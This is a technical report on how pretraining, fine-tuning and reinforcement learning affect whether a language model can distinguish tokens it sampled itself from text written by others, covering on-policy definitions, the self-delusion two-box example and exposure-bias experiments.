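# How pretraining and reinforcement learning affect a language model's recognition of its own tokens

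## What makes a token the model's own

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prefix, meaning all the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers train the network in two phases. Pretraining fits it to a very large body of existing text and produces a base model, which continues documents of any kind. Post-training is all the training after that, and it usually turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning.

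During pretraining, a model predicts only text from other sources, while in reinforcement learning it trains on text it has just written. A finished assistant's prefix contains its own earlier sentences along with users' questions, pasted documents and sometimes words that someone else has inserted into its answer. We need to define what makes a token the model's own before asking whether the model can tell these apart.

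### How a token joins the prefix

At each step of generation, the network computes a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and a small program outside the network draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the prefix. The network then runs again on the longer prefix. It receives the new token and its position but no information about where the token came from, so if a person types the same token in the same place, the network computes the same internal states, apart from rounding differences between machines.

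So the model has no memory of writing the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test suite for the cognitive capabilities of language models, describes self-recognition as "amnesic" attribution of authorship, which relies on statistical regularities in the text.

Chat systems label messages by role. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes special header tokens that give the source and destination of each message. But the assistant's header doesn't establish that the model generated all the text under it. A developer can open the assistant's turn, type the first few words of the answer and let the model continue from there. This added text, called a prefill, appears under the same header as the words the model sampled.

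A model's own tokens are usually called on-policy and all others off-policy. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that gives a distribution over actions in each state. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prefix as the state, the next token as the action, and the model as the policy. A token is on-policy if it was sampled from the model's own distribution given the prefix before it, and off-policy if it came from another source, such as a person, another model or an editor.

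Suppose a model samples "The cat slept on the roof" and an editor changes "roof" to "stove" before the model continues. The first five words are on-policy and "stove" is off-policy. The words the model writes next are on-policy again, because it samples them from its own distribution given the edited prefix. Now suppose the editor instead changes "slept" to "sang" and keeps the rest. The model sampled "on the roof" after "slept", and its probabilities would have been different after "sang", so strictly speaking those three words are no longer on-policy either.

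Whether a token is the model's own depends more on the distribution it follows than on which network sampled it. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) proves this with a filter on tokens sampled from an older version of the model. The filter accepts each token with a probability proportional to the current model's probability for that token divided by the older model's. Multiplying the older model's probability by this ratio leaves the current model's probability, so the accepted tokens follow the current model's distribution exactly, and no statistical test on them could distinguish them from fresh samples from the current model.

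### What teacher forcing trains

Pretraining uses a method that researchers call teacher forcing. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, write its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, in this form:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{w \in D}\ \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_0, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $D$ is the training corpus, $|D|$ the number of tokens in it, $\theta$ the network's parameters, and $w_i$ the token at position $i$ of a document. Each term is the log probability the network assigns to a corpus token given the corpus tokens before it, so the network's own guesses never enter the prefix. For example, if the corpus contains the sentence about the cat, training includes a term for "roof" after "The cat slept on the", even if the network had put nearly all its probability on "sat" after "The cat".

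If every token in a prefix had a label recording whether this model or someone else wrote it, the label would be "someone else" at every position in every term of the pretraining loss. A label that never varies cannot improve a prediction, so the loss does not train the network to infer it. G. and Lindsey (2026) reach the same conclusion in *From Simulation to Enaction*, arguing that a model has no incentive to recognize its own generations in pretraining because its outputs never affect its later inputs.

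Telling writers apart does lower the pretraining loss, since a network that tracks who wrote which post in a forum thread will predict the next post better. A base model may therefore be quite good at separating authors, although it was never one of the writers in its training data. Pretraining gave it no incentive to recognize its own samples, but it might still be able to, because a computation it learned for some other purpose might happen to respond differently to them.

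Machine-written text enters the corpus as fixed documents, like everything else. For example, the report on the open model family *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a late phase of base-model training that mixes in instruction data and reasoning traces of the sort that models produce.

The prefixes a model sees in training come from data, but as it generates text, more and more of the prefix is its own output. This mismatch is called exposure bias. How much harm it does is an empirical question, which this report discusses later.

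### Whose text post-training uses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is teacher forcing on example dialogues, except that only the assistant's tokens count as targets. The network reads the user's question but receives no gradient for predicting it. *Aegis* (2025), a paper on errors in multi-agent systems, gives the standard formula, which multiplies each log probability by 1 if the token belongs to the response and by 0 if it does not. The assistant's tokens may be written by people or generated by a model. For Llama 3, developers typically drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the latest chat model, used a reward model (a network that scores answers) to pick the best, and fine-tuned the pretrained network on those. The reasoning traces for the "Think" version of Olmo 3 came largely from two other companies' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Whether or not the source is closely related to the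 network being trained, the text stays fixed during training and includes no samples from the network's current state.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a loss that depends on how far training has moved each answer's log probability from its value under a frozen reference model. With $\Delta(y)$ for that shift, the loss is

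$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that controls how strongly the reference holds the model back. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient reaches the tokens of both answers, raising the preferred ones and lowering the rejected ones. The prompt gets none. In the original recipe both answers are samples from the reference model, usually the SFT model itself, which makes them on-policy at the first step and a little less so after each update. Olmo 3 Think went another way: the preferred answers came from Qwen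 3 32B and the rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. A network can lower that loss by telling one writer from another, but neither writer is the network in training.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier open post-training recipe, named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples an answer, and a program checks it, for instance by comparing a maths result with the known solution. The model gets a reward only if the answer passes. Olmo 3 samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's own. If two answers out of eight pass and each gets a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. Every token in the two passing answers then gets a weight of 0.75, and every token in the other six gets −0.25. Prompt tokens again get no weight. The answers are the model's own text, though a slightly earlier version of the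 model may have written them. The Tulu 3 setup, for example, always trained on its second-latest batch of samples.

In RLVR, the training prefix contains the model's own current writing, so updating the parameters changes the prefixes the model will see later. Pretraining lacks this feedback. But in the plain version of RLVR, every token in the answer is on-policy, so the model gets no direct practice at spotting a foreign token there. If the model learns anything about its own tokens from RLVR, it must do so indirectly. RLVR also tends to narrow the range of what a model writes, which makes recognition harder to measure through probabilities.

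Zhao and colleagues classify training methods by the source of their text. They count SFT and the usual form of DPO as off-policy learning and RLVR as on-policy learning. G. and Lindsey use the terms the same way.

### Surprisal and entropy

Two quantities make it possible to compare a token with the model's own predictions. The surprisal of a token is the negative log probability that the model gave it, measured here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Entropy is the surprisal to expect before the token appears, averaged over the model's own distribution:

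$$S(v) = -\ln p(v), \qquad H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

If a model gives "roof" a probability of 0.7, "floor" 0.2 and "stove" 0.1 after "The cat slept on the", the surprisals are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats. Their probability-weighted average is the entropy, 0.80 nats.

If the model itself supplies the next token, it draws each candidate $v$ with probability $p(v)$, so the average surprisal is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}[S(v)] = \sum_v p(v)\,(-\ln p(v)) = H$$

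For on-policy tokens, average surprisal equals average entropy. A single token's surprisal can be above or below the entropy, but the differences cancel out over a long stretch of the model's own text. G. and Lindsey express the difference as a fraction of entropy, $(S-H)/H$, which is 1.87 for "stove" and −0.56 for "roof" in the example.

This identity need not hold for text by another writer. An editor who always puts "stove" produces an average surprisal of 2.30 nats, and one who always puts "roof" produces 0.36. The second case shows that text can be too predictable to be a sample, which is easy to overlook because people tend to expect foreign text to be surprising. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the point with a biased coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The single most likely result of 100 flips is 100 heads, but anyone who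 saw that result would doubt that the coin had produced it.

The comparison can also fail to detect foreign tokens. If a writer picks "roof" about 64 per cent of the time, "floor" the other 36 per cent and "stove" never, the average surprisal of the writer's tokens almost equals the model's entropy. A lasting gap between surprisal and entropy is therefore evidence that tokens are foreign, but the lack of a gap is only weak evidence that they are the model's own.

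In practice, people often sample from an altered distribution, either by lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities, or by cutting off unlikely tokens. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) lists several such methods, all of which suppress low-probability tokens. The identity then fails when surprisal and entropy are computed from the original probabilities. In the extreme case, where the program always takes the top token, the cat example gives a surprisal of 0.36 against an entropy of 0.80, even though the model produced all of the text.

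Both quantities depend only on the text and the model's parameters, so the network could in principle compute something like them as it processes the text, without a label. This does not mean that any network does so.

### Three meanings of recognition

"Recognition" covers at least three different findings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A model's outputs may differ depending on whether it wrote the preceding tokens. It might predict the next token more confidently after its own text than after someone else's, or continue differently after an inserted mistake than after one it made itself. Such a difference doesn't necessarily show that the model recognizes its own tokens, because another writer's text may simply be harder for any reader to predict.

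The network's internal states may also contain information about the source that doesn't show in what it writes. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property from those states. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that internal states hold information beyond what appears in next-token predictions, and that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that some of this information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later computation. To show that the model uses the information, an experimenter has to alter the internal state and see whether the output changes accordingly.

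The remaining sense is verbal, meaning that the model answers correctly when asked whether it wrote a text. This is what most of the literature means by self-recognition, which *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) defines as models' ability to identify texts they have generated. Correctly claiming a text is weak evidence by itself, because a model that claims every text will be right about all of its own. The model must deny writing other texts too. Its answer may also rest on something other than surprisal. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model might compare the words in its turn with internal traces of what it had been about to write.

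Explicit recognition means that a model says in words whether tokens are its own. Implicit recognition means any difference in how a model processes its own and foreign tokens, in its outputs or its internal states, whether or not the model can report that difference.

The first question is whether a base model learns to recognize on-policy tokens, implicitly or explicitly, even though teacher forcing on other people's text never requires it to distinguish its own tokens from others. The second is whether, if post-training strengthens this recognition, the gain comes from training on the model's own samples or whether SFT and DPO on text from elsewhere would have been enough.

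## Why an agent should treat its own tokens differently: the two-box example

Pretraining gives a model no incentive to recognize its own tokens, but Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues argue in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a theoretical report from DeepMind, that recognizing them would be useful. Another writer's token can be evidence about the world, while a token the model sampled itself gives it no new information about the world. Their smallest example is a game with two boxes.

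### The prize and the frog

One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

Let $\Theta$ be the box with the prize, $A$ the box the player opens, and $O$ the result, $+1$ for the prize and $-1$ for the frog. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, only one arrangement fits, and the model predicts the result by conditioning on that choice:

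$$P(O{=}{+1} \mid A{=}1)=\sum_\theta P(O{=}{+1}\mid\theta,A{=}1)\,P(\theta\mid A{=}1)=1\cdot 1+0\cdot 0=1$$

This is correct, because the expert never misses.

When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it samples a box from its prediction of the expert's move. If it picks box 1, that choice joins the prefix, and by the same formula the model predicts the prize with probability 1, although the true chance is 1/2. The same happens if it picks box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, since the model treats its own random pick as evidence about where the prize is.

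The error comes from the term $P(\theta\mid A{=}1)$. Bayes' rule computes it from the expert's probability of opening box 1, which is 1 if the prize is there and 0 if not. But the model made this pick, and its probability of picking box 1 was 1/2 wherever the prize was. With 1/2 in place of the expert's probabilities, the factor cancels:

$$P(\theta\mid do(A{=}1))=\frac{\tfrac12 P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\tfrac12 P(\theta')}=P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

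$$P(O{=}{+1}\mid do(A{=}1))=1\cdot\tfrac12+0\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

The notation $do(A{=}1)$, from the mathematics of causation, means that someone set $A$ to 1 from outside the process that normally determines it. The action still has its usual effects, so opening box 1 reveals its contents, but the action no longer gives evidence about its usual causes.

The prize's location is a hidden confounder, a variable that influences both an action and its outcome but is missing from the records. It makes opening a box correlate perfectly with finding the prize, even though opening a box doesn't put the prize there.

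More records of the same kind would not help. A proof in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) uses a demonstrator who sees a fair coin and chooses action 1 or 0 to match it. In the first environment the outcome copies the action, and in the second it copies the coin. The recordings are identical, but if someone forces action 1, the outcome is always 1 in the first environment and is 1 half the time in the second. The two-box example has the same ambiguity. Ortega and colleagues note that the confident prediction would be right if opening a box determined where the prize was. The model therefore needs to know what causes what, which it can't learn from these records.

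### Repeated choices

Feedback might correct the mistake in a longer game. Ortega and colleagues tried a bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms. The best of five arms pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and loses. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any one other arm, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. The loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. The odds therefore double, and the model becomes more confident in an arm that has just lost. If it treats the pull as an intervention, only the loss changes the odds, which fall to a third of what they were. In three runs of 20 rounds, a model that conditioned on its own pulls settled mainly on arm 3 in one run, arm 1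 (the best arm) in another, and arm 2 in the third. A model that treated its pulls as interventions settled mainly on arm 1 in all three of its runs.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied the same kind of bandit over 2,000 steps. At some noise levels, a learner that treated its own past actions as the expert's matched the expert. At slightly different levels, it repeated its first arm indefinitely, and that arm is correct in one episode out of five. A learner that treated its past actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Engineers had already seen this repetition, called latching, in self-driving systems that learned from human drivers but kept repeating their own last steering or braking action.

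### Guesses in text

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give an example with text. A model is answering a question about a research paper. It doesn't know who wrote the paper, so it guesses "Maxwell". The prefix now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. People who write such statements usually know who the author is, so the model may then treat the guess as fact and add claims that depend on it.

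Suppose two authors are equally likely, and 90 per cent of people who name one know the answer while the rest guess. A reader who sees "Maxwell" in someone else's text should give it a probability of 0.95 (0.9 from the informed writers plus half of the remaining 0.1). A model that wrote "Maxwell" as a guess should still give it a probability of 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues write out the general case for a prefix in which a user supplies the tokens $u_1$ and $u_2$ and the model samples $m$ between them. Here $\theta$ stands for anything the human writers knew and the model can't see, including their intentions:

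$$P(\theta\mid u_1,do(m),u_2)\ \propto\ P(\theta)\,P(u_1\mid\theta)\,P(u_2\mid\theta,u_1,m)$$

Ordinary conditioning has one more factor, $P(m\mid\theta,u_1)$, the probability that a writer who knew $\theta$ would have chosen the model's token. If that factor is the same for every $\theta$, it cancels and the source of the token makes no difference. This must be true, or nearly true, of many tokens, such as "the", which gives very little evidence about who wrote a paper.

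The problem also disappears when the prefix already reveals what the expert knew. If the boxes are made of glass, the model can see the prize, so conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. The same is true when a model adds two numbers from its prompt or summarizes a document in its context. It should also be true for a fact the model learned thoroughly in pretraining, because its answer is then as good as an informed writer's. The problem remains for tokens where the model was unsure and an informed writer would not have been.

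### The proposed teaching signals

To remove the delusion, Ortega and colleagues change the model's training. They keep the usual prediction loss for observations, meaning text or events from outside the model, and call this factual teaching.

For actions, Ortega and colleagues use counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's action, then samples its own action, which goes into the history. The expert, who knows $\theta$, reveals the action they would have taken at that point, and the loss is the surprisal of that action. The expert's action never enters the history. The model therefore trains on histories that contain its own actions and their consequences, with the expert's action as the target at each step. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way converges to the predictions that treat its past actions as interventions.

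The method needs an expert present during training, and recorded demonstrations can't replace one. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with box 2 can't supply this either, because the prize may have been in a different box that time. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues left training from recordings alone as an open problem, and supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of dialogues is this kind of training.

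Douglas and colleagues tested a less demanding remedy, training the model again on its own attempts. They built a padlock game with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed each time. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, first trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so it learned to predict success once it had flipped the last switches. Then it trained on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. A measure of the error in its predictions of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks it opened hardly changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The model had learned that its own choices didn't reveal the code, which is the correction the theory prescribes, but it hadn't learned anything more about the code itself.

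### Simulators and the missing loop

With text, the hidden variable can also be who is writing. *Simulators* (janus, 2022), an influential essay on the GPT models, describes a base model as a simulator, a rule that extends whatever situation the prompt sets up, much as the laws of physics extend a starting state. The characters in the text are its simulacra, and the network is not the same thing as any of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this picture to finished assistants, proposing that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

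*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates the simulator view with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The chatbot doesn't choose an object at the start, unless it writes one down somewhere. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and the set of possible objects shrinks. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the answers just as well.

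In this game the chatbot can safely condition on its own words. No object was chosen beforehand, so answering that the object is alive makes it so, just as opening a box determines where the prize is in one version of the two-box game. The same is true of fiction. But the author of a real paper was settled before the chatbot wrote anything. So even a model that recognized its own tokens perfectly would also have to distinguish text that creates a fact from text that reports one in order to use those tokens correctly.

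Douglas and colleagues use a three-round card game to show another way that uncertainty about the writer can distort a model's choices. A player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and every other sequence loses. When players choose at random, 1/8 of games start with a diamond and win, and 1/4 start with a heart and win. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. But it would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then imitate the winners who started that way, and they all played two more diamonds. Its first choice reflects how random players would continue, even though the model will make the later choices itself.

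Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, trace such problems to a missing connection between acting and perceiving. They draw on active inference, a neuroscience theory that organisms reduce their prediction errors both by updating their model of the world and by acting on the world. Language models also act, since people read and use what they write. But at the time, a new generation was trained only about once a year, and little information about earlier models' effects reached it. While a model is generating text, its outputs also join its inputs with nothing to tell them apart. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric symptom in which people can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences. Ortega and colleagues describe how the brain is thought to avoid this problem by sending a copy of each motor command to the sensory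 system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to tighten as model-written text entered later training sets, as developers fine-tuned on user conversations, and perhaps through continuous learning. They predicted that this would make models more self-aware. In an earlier essay, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), Kulveit and Hadshar suggested, in what they called speculation, that a concept of "self" may develop in any system that has to model where its own actions come from. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) argues that a model's tokens, together with their effects through the software around it, can now be seen as closing the loop. Reinforcement learning certainly closes one during training. These are reasons to expect self-recognition, but they don't identify a training step that would produce it.

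### From useful to learned

The two-box game is simple enough to check whether training would produce recognition. Suppose the model opened the box in a fraction $q$ of the training games and the expert in the rest, with no label to show which. After an opened box, the prediction with the lowest loss is

$$P(\text{prize})=(1-q)\cdot 1+q\cdot\tfrac12=1-\tfrac q2$$

Pretraining corresponds to $q=0$. The best prediction is 1, and a model that predicted 1/2 to allow for its own picks would have a higher loss. At the other extreme, where all the games are the model's own, the best prediction is 1/2. This removes the delusion, but the model hasn't learned to tell its own picks from an expert's, so it would also predict 1/2 after an expert's pick. The successful learner that Swamy and colleagues describe works this way, by assuming that every past action was its own.

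Recognition lowers the loss only when $q$ is strictly between 0 and 1. At $q=1/2$ the model predicts 3/4, which is wrong for both players, and a mark on its own picks would correct both predictions. Without a mark, a single pick doesn't reveal who made it, because the expert and the model each open box 1 half the time. A model can learn to tell the sources apart only if its training mixes them and they differ detectably, whether by a label or by the statistics of a longer text.

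Chat headers label the user's words. Within the assistant's turn, plain reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards resembles $q=1$, because the model sampled every token there. Answers that build on a wrong guess tend to fail the check, so this training could make a model more willing to doubt the text already in its turn. But the model would have no reason to treat a guess it sampled differently from one that somebody typed in, and it could learn to correct planted errors without recognizing that it didn't write them.

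A model might also avoid the delusion without training on its own samples. Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model and more data of the same kind can't remove it, which is right when every writer in the data knows the answer. But the web also contains many people who are guessing. A capable predictor could infer from a run of failures that the current writer doesn't know the answer, and stop treating that writer's choices as evidence.

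Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) report a consistent result in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave Gemma 2 models the history of a ten-armed bandit in which one action appeared up to 100 times in a row. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, even when its reward was low, while the model with 27 billion did so 14 per cent of the time. Schmied and colleagues attribute the copying to supervised pretraining. Reinforcement learning on the small model's own reasoning reduced copying from 70 to 35 per cent for histories with up to ten repetitions, though it stayed high after many. The larger model rarely copied even without this extra training. A random policy generated the histories, so the experiment measures how models use past actions, not whether they recognize their own.

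G. and Lindsey suggest that recognition could also reduce the noise that sampling adds, because a model that recognizes it is acting could make its output distribution more deterministic. But a model could get the same benefit by doing this throughout the assistant's turn, again without distinguishing its own words from inserted ones. G. and Lindsey find that post-trained models process their own text differently from other models' text, but the usefulness of recognition can't explain that difference by itself, because training could have produced the same benefits without recognition.

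## How teacher-forced models continue their own text

When a base model generates text, it must continue prefixes containing its own mistakes and odd phrases, which are rare in its training data. This problem is called exposure bias. If such prefixes make the model's predictions worse or less certain, its own text affects it differently than human text does. Researchers have studied exposure bias since 2015 and disagree about how large the effect is.

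### The origin of the worry

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues studied networks that captioned images and parsed sentences. They described how one wrong guess could put such a network in a state it had never reached in training, where its next guess was likely to be worse.

Their remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly gives the network either the true previous word or a word sampled from its own prediction at each position during training. True words are more likely early in training and sampled words later, but the target is always the true next word. This raised the score on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human-written captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A network that trained only on its own samples from the start scored 11.2. When Bengio and colleagues replaced the sampled words with random ones, the score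 was 29.2, so part of the benefit came from practice with wrong inputs of any kind.

Scheduled sampling mixes the network's own words with human words in the same prefix, without labeling which are which. As in the two-box game with $q$ between 0 and 1, a network would have a lower loss if it could recognize the sampled words and give them less weight. The experiments measured output quality, so they don't show whether the networks learned to do this.

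*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named exposure bias and pointed out a flaw in scheduled sampling. The target at each position is the true sentence's word at that position, whatever the network has written so far. If the true sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", the fifth target word is still "walk", so training teaches the network to write "walk" twice. The paper's method, MIXER, starts with teacher forcing and gradually moves to reinforcement learning, with a reward for overlap between the network's sentence and a human one. Developers now train assistants in roughly the same order.

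MIXER beat the teacher-forced baseline at summarization, translation and captioning. But Ranzato and colleagues trained MIXER both on its own samples and directly for the score they used to judge it, so the improvement doesn't show how much exposure bias had hurt the baseline.

### Swapping the prefix

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested the harm directly. If a model writes badly because its prefix is its own work, it should write better when the prefix comes from a person. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article. Either the article or the model supplied the next 20 to 60 tokens, and the model then wrote 20 more, which they scored. Their measure is the ratio

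$$\frac{\text{score after human prefixes}}{\text{score after the model's own prefixes}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the model does worse after its own text. With BLEU as the score, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 at every prefix length. A comparison of human prefixes with versions whose words were shuffled gave a ratio that rose from 1.06 at 20 tokens to 1.10 at 60. For the model's own text, results were similar with prefixes of 80 or 100 tokens, and with sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens.

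BLEU is not very sensitive here, because even scrambling the prefix completely lowered the score by only 6 to 10 per cent. A more sensitive test compares the model's next-token probabilities with the true ones, but nobody knows the true probabilities for human text. He et al. therefore treated the output of their 16-layer model as the "true" text. They trained a 4-layer model on that output and measured the distance between the two models' predictions using Jensen-Shannon divergence. The distance was 1 to 3 per cent larger after the small model's own prefixes than after the large model's. Shuffled prefixes increased it by about 87 to 89 per cent.

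The model also recovered from damaged prefixes. After a scrambled passage ending "Air Marshal against West April July", it wrote readable sentences about a wing commander and his squadron's victories. When He and colleagues had the model write more text between a shuffled prefix and the part they scored, the loss of quality shrank. They suggest that this self-recovery keeps small errors from accumulating.

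Human raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of the continuations 3.74 after 20 tokens of human prefix and 3.72 after 20 tokens of the model's own. At 60 tokens, the scores were 3.61 and 3.59. Ratings of how well each continuation fitted its context differed slightly more, by 0.11 to 0.13 points, but a poorly written prefix is harder to fit.

One comparison model, ScratchGAN, never trained with teacher forcing. It learned by generating text for a second network, which was learning to tell that text from human writing. Most of ScratchGAN's ratios were below 1, meaning that its predictions were closer to the truth after its own prefixes than after human ones. ScratchGAN wrote worse text overall than a teacher-forced model, but its result suggests that training a model on its own output can change which prefixes it handles best.

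He and colleagues also question whether teacher forcing is biased at all. The log probabilities of a text's tokens sum to the log probability of the whole text, so the pretraining loss also fits the model's distribution over whole texts, which is the distribution it samples from. A model that fitted the data perfectly would write prefixes with the same statistics as the data, so exposure bias can arise only in an imperfect model. They also caution that a model that ignored its prefix entirely would easily pass their own measure.

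### Counting accumulated errors

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, using a theory from imitation learning, the study of machines that learn by copying an expert. Suppose a model makes an error with probability $\epsilon$ at each step as long as its prefix comes from the expert. Over $T$ steps, it would make $T\epsilon$ errors on average if they had no after-effects. In the worst case, one error ruins every later step, so an error at step $t$ costs $T-t+1$. The expected total is then at most

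$$\epsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\epsilon$$

The total error when the model runs on its own prefixes, which they call regret and write $R$, should then satisfy

$$T\epsilon \le R \le T^2\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 500$, the lower limit is 0.5 errors and the upper limit is 250. The lower limit depends on the assumption that the model does no better on its own prefixes than on the expert's, and ScratchGAN seems to violate that assumption.

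To apply this to text, Arora and colleagues measured error as a divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of an "oracle". The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the oracle was another GPT-2 that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia. They gave the model 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and let it continue each one to at most 512 tokens. The excess error, $(R - T\epsilon)/T\epsilon$, is zero if errors don't accumulate.

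They compared several ways of choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and beam search keeps several partial texts and returns the most probable one. Top-k sampling draws from the $k$ most probable tokens, while top-p sampling draws from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to $p$. A temperature of 1.2 flattens the distribution slightly.

| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
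|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 69.7% | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 61.0% | 0.90 |
| Top-p sampling ($p=0.94$) | 48.7% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39.4% | 0.19 |
| Top-k sampling ($k=100$) | 35.4% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 24.8% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

Arora and colleagues report that the total error grew "near-quadratically" with length, which describes the shape of the curve, not its height. For a text of 400 tokens, the upper limit $T^2\epsilon$ corresponds to an excess of 39,900 per cent. An excess of 39 per cent is therefore very close to the lower limit, although it increases steadily with length.

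They also found that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts human text, doesn't reveal the problem. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on human prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own prefixes. Two models with equal perplexity could therefore behave quite differently when continuing their own text.

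### Why the measurements disagree

Length accounts for much of the difference. He and colleagues tested prefixes of up to about 100 tokens, while Arora and colleagues followed texts for several hundred. If the excess error for plain sampling grows linearly to 39 per cent over about 460 generated tokens, it would be about 5 per cent over the first 60, or 10 per cent at the sixtieth token alone. The comparison is rough, but these figures are much closer to the 1 to 3 per cent in the prefix-swapping experiment.

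*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) also finds that the effect builds up slowly, in a model that predicts stock-exchange messages instead of prose. When the pretrained model ran on its own output, its divergence from real messages was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 messages of a run as in the first 25. The divergence between different sets of real messages stayed flat.

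The metrics also differ. Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, but the divergence in the GPT-2 experiment has no upper limit. It becomes very large where the oracle assigns substantial probability to a token and the model assigns it almost none. A few such positions can raise the average a lot, but they would barely change the average Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The decoding method matters most for the highest figures. Greedy decoding made GPT-2 loop, for example by repeating a sentence about the breaking of a blockade. Such text is too predictable to be a sample from the model's distribution, so the 61 per cent figure for greedy decoding doesn't strictly apply to on-policy tokens. The 39 per cent figure for plain sampling is the relevant one.

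The results also depend on which model evaluates the text. A fine-tuned GPT-2 may be wrong about what should follow a strange passage, and because it started as the same network as the model under test, the two may make the same mistakes. That could help explain why a temperature of 1.2, which adds more unlikely words, gave the lowest excess error. Arora and colleagues suggest instead that the extra randomness keeps the text from becoming repetitive. Either way, low excess error means that the two networks make similar predictions on a text, which may still not resemble human writing.

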